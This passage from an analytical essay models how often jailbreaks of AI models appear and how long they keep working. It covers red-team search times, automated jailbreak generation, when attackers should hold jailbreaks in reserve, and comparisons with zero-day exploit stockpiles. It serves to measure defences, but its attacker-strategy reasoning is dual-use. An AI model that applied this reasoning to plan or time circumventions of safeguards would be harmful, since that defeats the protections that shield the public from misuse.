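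Updates that stop many attacks at once break the assumption of independence. Suppose updates come at random and each one stops every working attack. The mean lifetime L is then the average time between updates, which is eight weeks in the first row of the table and four weeks in the other two. The mean number of working attacks is still rL, but the attacks now overlap more and leave more time with none. No attack works if nobody has found one since the last update, which has probability 1 / (1 + rL). The three percentages in the table therefore fall to 67%, 50% and 33%. An update can also make several old attacks work again at once.

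Arrivals can cluster too. If one new technique yields five strings that all stop working at the same time, counting each string as a separate arrival exaggerates how often some attack works. The tester should instead count each technique as one arrival and use the lifetime of its family of strings for L.

Attackers may also search for a new attack only when the old one stops working. If a team takes a day to find each replacement and the provider blocks each attack after a week, the team has a working attack seven days out of every eight, or 88% of the time.

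### Shorter lifetimes or fewer arrivals

A string-level patch shortens L, but attackers can reword the string, so r stays about the same. A general defence also lowers r, because it makes new attacks harder to find. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them, which ended their lifetimes. But the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods, so it evidently did not think the fixes had brought r close to zero.

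In the formula, cutting either L or r tenfold reduces the time with a working attack by the same amount, from 86% to 18% if we start from the first row of the table. But cutting L leaves attackers with 13 attacks a year that last under six days each, while cutting r leaves them with about one a year that lasts eight weeks. The 13 short attacks are much worse when a single answer can do great harm, though they may be of little use to an attacker who needs months of help.

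A provider can also shorten L only so much by responding to reports. It can't respond to an attack before somebody notices it, and an attack that its finder keeps secret may go unnoticed.

### Measuring arrivals with red teams

Attackers don't announce what they find, so nobody can observe r directly. The nearest substitute is the time a red team (experts who attack a system with permission) needs to find a new working attack. Dividing the hours attackers spend searching each week by the hours needed per attack gives r.

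In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

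At six hours per attack, finding one new attack every four weeks takes an hour and a half of expert searching a week. A single expert working full time would find almost seven a week. Even if the provider stopped each one within a week, some attack would work more than 99% of the time. To keep the model free of working attacks 90% of the time against that one expert, the provider would have to raise the search time to about 380 hours per attack.

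Anthropic's Fable 5 may have passed that mark, since testers had spent thousands of hours on it by June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, the average time needed to find one is probably above 1,000 hours. That estimate assumes all testers are equally skilled, and it doesn't cover narrower jailbreaks, which people did find.

However, one search is weak evidence about the average search time. If search times vary as lifetimes do under a constant hazard, a single search of six hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. The same problem affects the best-known sign of progress, the rise in search time from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two systems released six months apart. With one search of each system, a 40-fold difference is only just larger than chance could plausibly explain. The attacks themselves are better evidence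 of progress, because the UK AI Security Institute broke the first system with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second.

### Keeping effort and skill fixed

Safeguards may have changed between 2025 and 2026 even though the search times, seven hours and six hours, were similar. The earlier search concerned biology and the later one hacking, and attack times vary greatly by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders make progress, the attackers also build more sophisticated systems. A constant search time could therefore mean that both sides improved equally.

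Counting hours of human work also leaves out the work done by machines. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In February 2026 the institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Providers also automate their searches. Forkast reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A provider that finds and fixes attacks before release lowers r for everyone else, but only for the kinds of attack its own search can find.

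Official testers may also have advantages that criminals lack. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could attack others separately. An outsider with the same skill would presumably need longer, but r depends on the combined effort of many outsiders.

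To compare two versions of a model, a tester should run the same frozen attacker against both with the same budget, as in the fresh search proposed earlier, then repeat the comparison with the newest attacker. If the old attacker takes ten times as long on the new version but the new attacker takes only twice as long, the defence has improved mainly against known methods. The tester can also measure effort in money instead of hours. At under $300 per attack, the price for the two weaker models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a tester spending $300 a week would find at least one new jailbreak a week on average.

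OpenAI already publishes tests that partly separate L from r. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports retests of jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which show whether old attacks still fail. It also reports tests with automated attackers that had played no part in training the model, measuring how often the model resisted all of n attempts as n grew. If that curve declines more slowly on a new model, the same attackers need longer to succeed, which is evidence of a lower r. Those attackers faced the model without the classifiers that surround it in use, so the results can't give r for the service that customers use.

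### Attacks held in reserve

Red teams report the jailbreaks they find, but a criminal or a spy may wait before using one. Under the formula for the value of waiting in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, the best delay is h / ln 2 − k, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and k is the doubling time of AI capabilities. If k is 4.3 months, waiting is worthwhile when the half-life exceeds about three months.

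| Half-life | Best delay | Expected value, compared with using it now | Chance that it has died by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.0 | – |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 | 40% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 | 53% |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 | 58% |

If the half-life is a year, the attacker accepts a more than 50% chance of ending up with nothing, because the jailbreak would be worth four times as much if it still worked.

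The results are sensitive to k. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubled about every eight months. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life exceeds five and a half months, and the best delay for a half-life of a year falls from 13 months to nine. The institute has since found that the doubling time has shortened, which favours waiting.

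The assumption about value matters even more. The essay adds one unit of value each time capabilities double, but acknowledges in a footnote that the true value could level off or grow faster. If value doubled along with capabilities, an attacker would do best to wait forever when the jailbreak's half-life exceeds 4.3 months and to attack immediately when it is shorter. If value levelled off after one doubling, no attacker would benefit from waiting longer than 4.3 months. The best delay is also shorter for an attacker who might be arrested or lose interest. If that risk is as large as the risk of the jailbreak ceasing to work, the best delay for a half-life of a year drops to about four months.

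A more basic problem is that the formula allows only one use. An attacker who could use a jailbreak every month without shortening its life would gain nothing by waiting. Waiting makes sense only if use raises the hazard, as the essay argues it does, but the formula gives used and unused jailbreaks the same half-life. To decide when to use a jailbreak, the attacker needs to know how much sooner it stops working once in use, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

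The attacker's choice also depends on r. Someone who can find another jailbreak in six hours has little reason to save this one, but each is worth guarding if finding one takes 1,000 hours. Better defences could therefore lead attackers to hold back a larger share of the jailbreaks they find, making the number seen in public fall faster than the number that exist. The opposite may happen as models improve. The essay suggests that skilled groups who now find AI too weak for their purposes will start looking for jailbreaks, which would raise r even if the safeguards stayed the same.

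Secret attacks can easily contribute more to rL than public ones. Suppose the public attacks on a model match the last row of the first table, so that at least one of them works 39% of the time. If attackers also find one secret attack a year and each lasts a year, rL rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and somebody has a working attack 78% of the time, but a study of only public attacks would still find 39%.

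Such a study also can't show how long secret attacks last. They may last longer than public ones, because using an attack makes it easier to patch and because attackers have the most reason to save the attacks they expect to last. But a secret attack may depend on details of one model and stop working when the provider replaces it, and a provider may leave a minor public jailbreak unpatched for years. The standard correction for left truncation can't recover attacks that never enter any dataset.

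### Lessons from zero-day exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a rare dataset of secret software attacks, made up of 207 exploits that a private group had accumulated between 2002 and 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw for which the vendor has released no fix. Their survival analysis used the 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still secret or had been made public by someone else. Of these, 63 had become public.

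The Kaplan–Meier median lifetime was 5.1 years, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.6. A quarter of the exploits became public within 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The curve never reached zero, so Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard to estimate the mean, which was 6.9 years. They found no clear link between an exploit's lifetime and the type of flaw, the platform or whether the source code was open, though the sample was small for such comparisons.

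*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* is best known for its estimate that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of exploits in a year. This seems to conflict with its mean lifetime of 6.9 years, since a constant hazard of 1 / 6.9 per year implies that 13.5% become public each year. The figures probably differ because the 5.7% is a median across years and the stockpile behind it included exploits left out of the survival analysis. Using 5.7% as the hazard would more than double the estimated lifetime.

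These lifetimes are also hard to compare with those of jailbreaks because death is defined differently. Ablon and Bogart count an exploit as dead when its flaw becomes public. They left out 21 exploits that had stopped working on current software because the vendor had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw. A jailbreak study counts an attack as dead even if an update stops it by accident. Several exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that code changes ended more exploits than rediscovery did, so a typical exploit probably stops working on up-to-date software well before 6.9 years.

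None of the developers believed that a customer's use of an exploit had led to its discovery, although customers don't report their use to the developers. This is weak evidence that a secret jailbreak could be used without being discovered, because every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, whereas an exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the vendor can't see it. Secrecy does seem to help exploits last. Seven that the group had bought from outsiders became public after an average of only 1.4 years, though that is a very small sample.

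The lifetimes in years therefore don't apply to jailbreaks, but the method does. A company or government red team that keeps dated records of its unreported jailbreaks could draw the same kind of survival curve. Two teams could also compare lists to estimate how many attacks neither has found. If one team finds 20 techniques, the other finds 15 and three appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. The true number is higher if both teams look in the same easy places, and lower if they specialise in different ones, as Ablon and Bogart suspect that public and private searchers do.

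A stockpile is also much harder to maintain when the attacks in it stop working quickly. RAND, which published Ablon and Bogart's study, has separately estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost one programme $125 million to $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will last. To be 95% sure of having at least five working attacks at any time, an attacker needs rL to be about 9. That means finding 1.3 new exploits a year if they last 6.9 years, or about 60 new jailbreaks a year if they last eight weeks. But if each jailbreak takes an expert six hours to find, one person could find all 60 in nine weeks.
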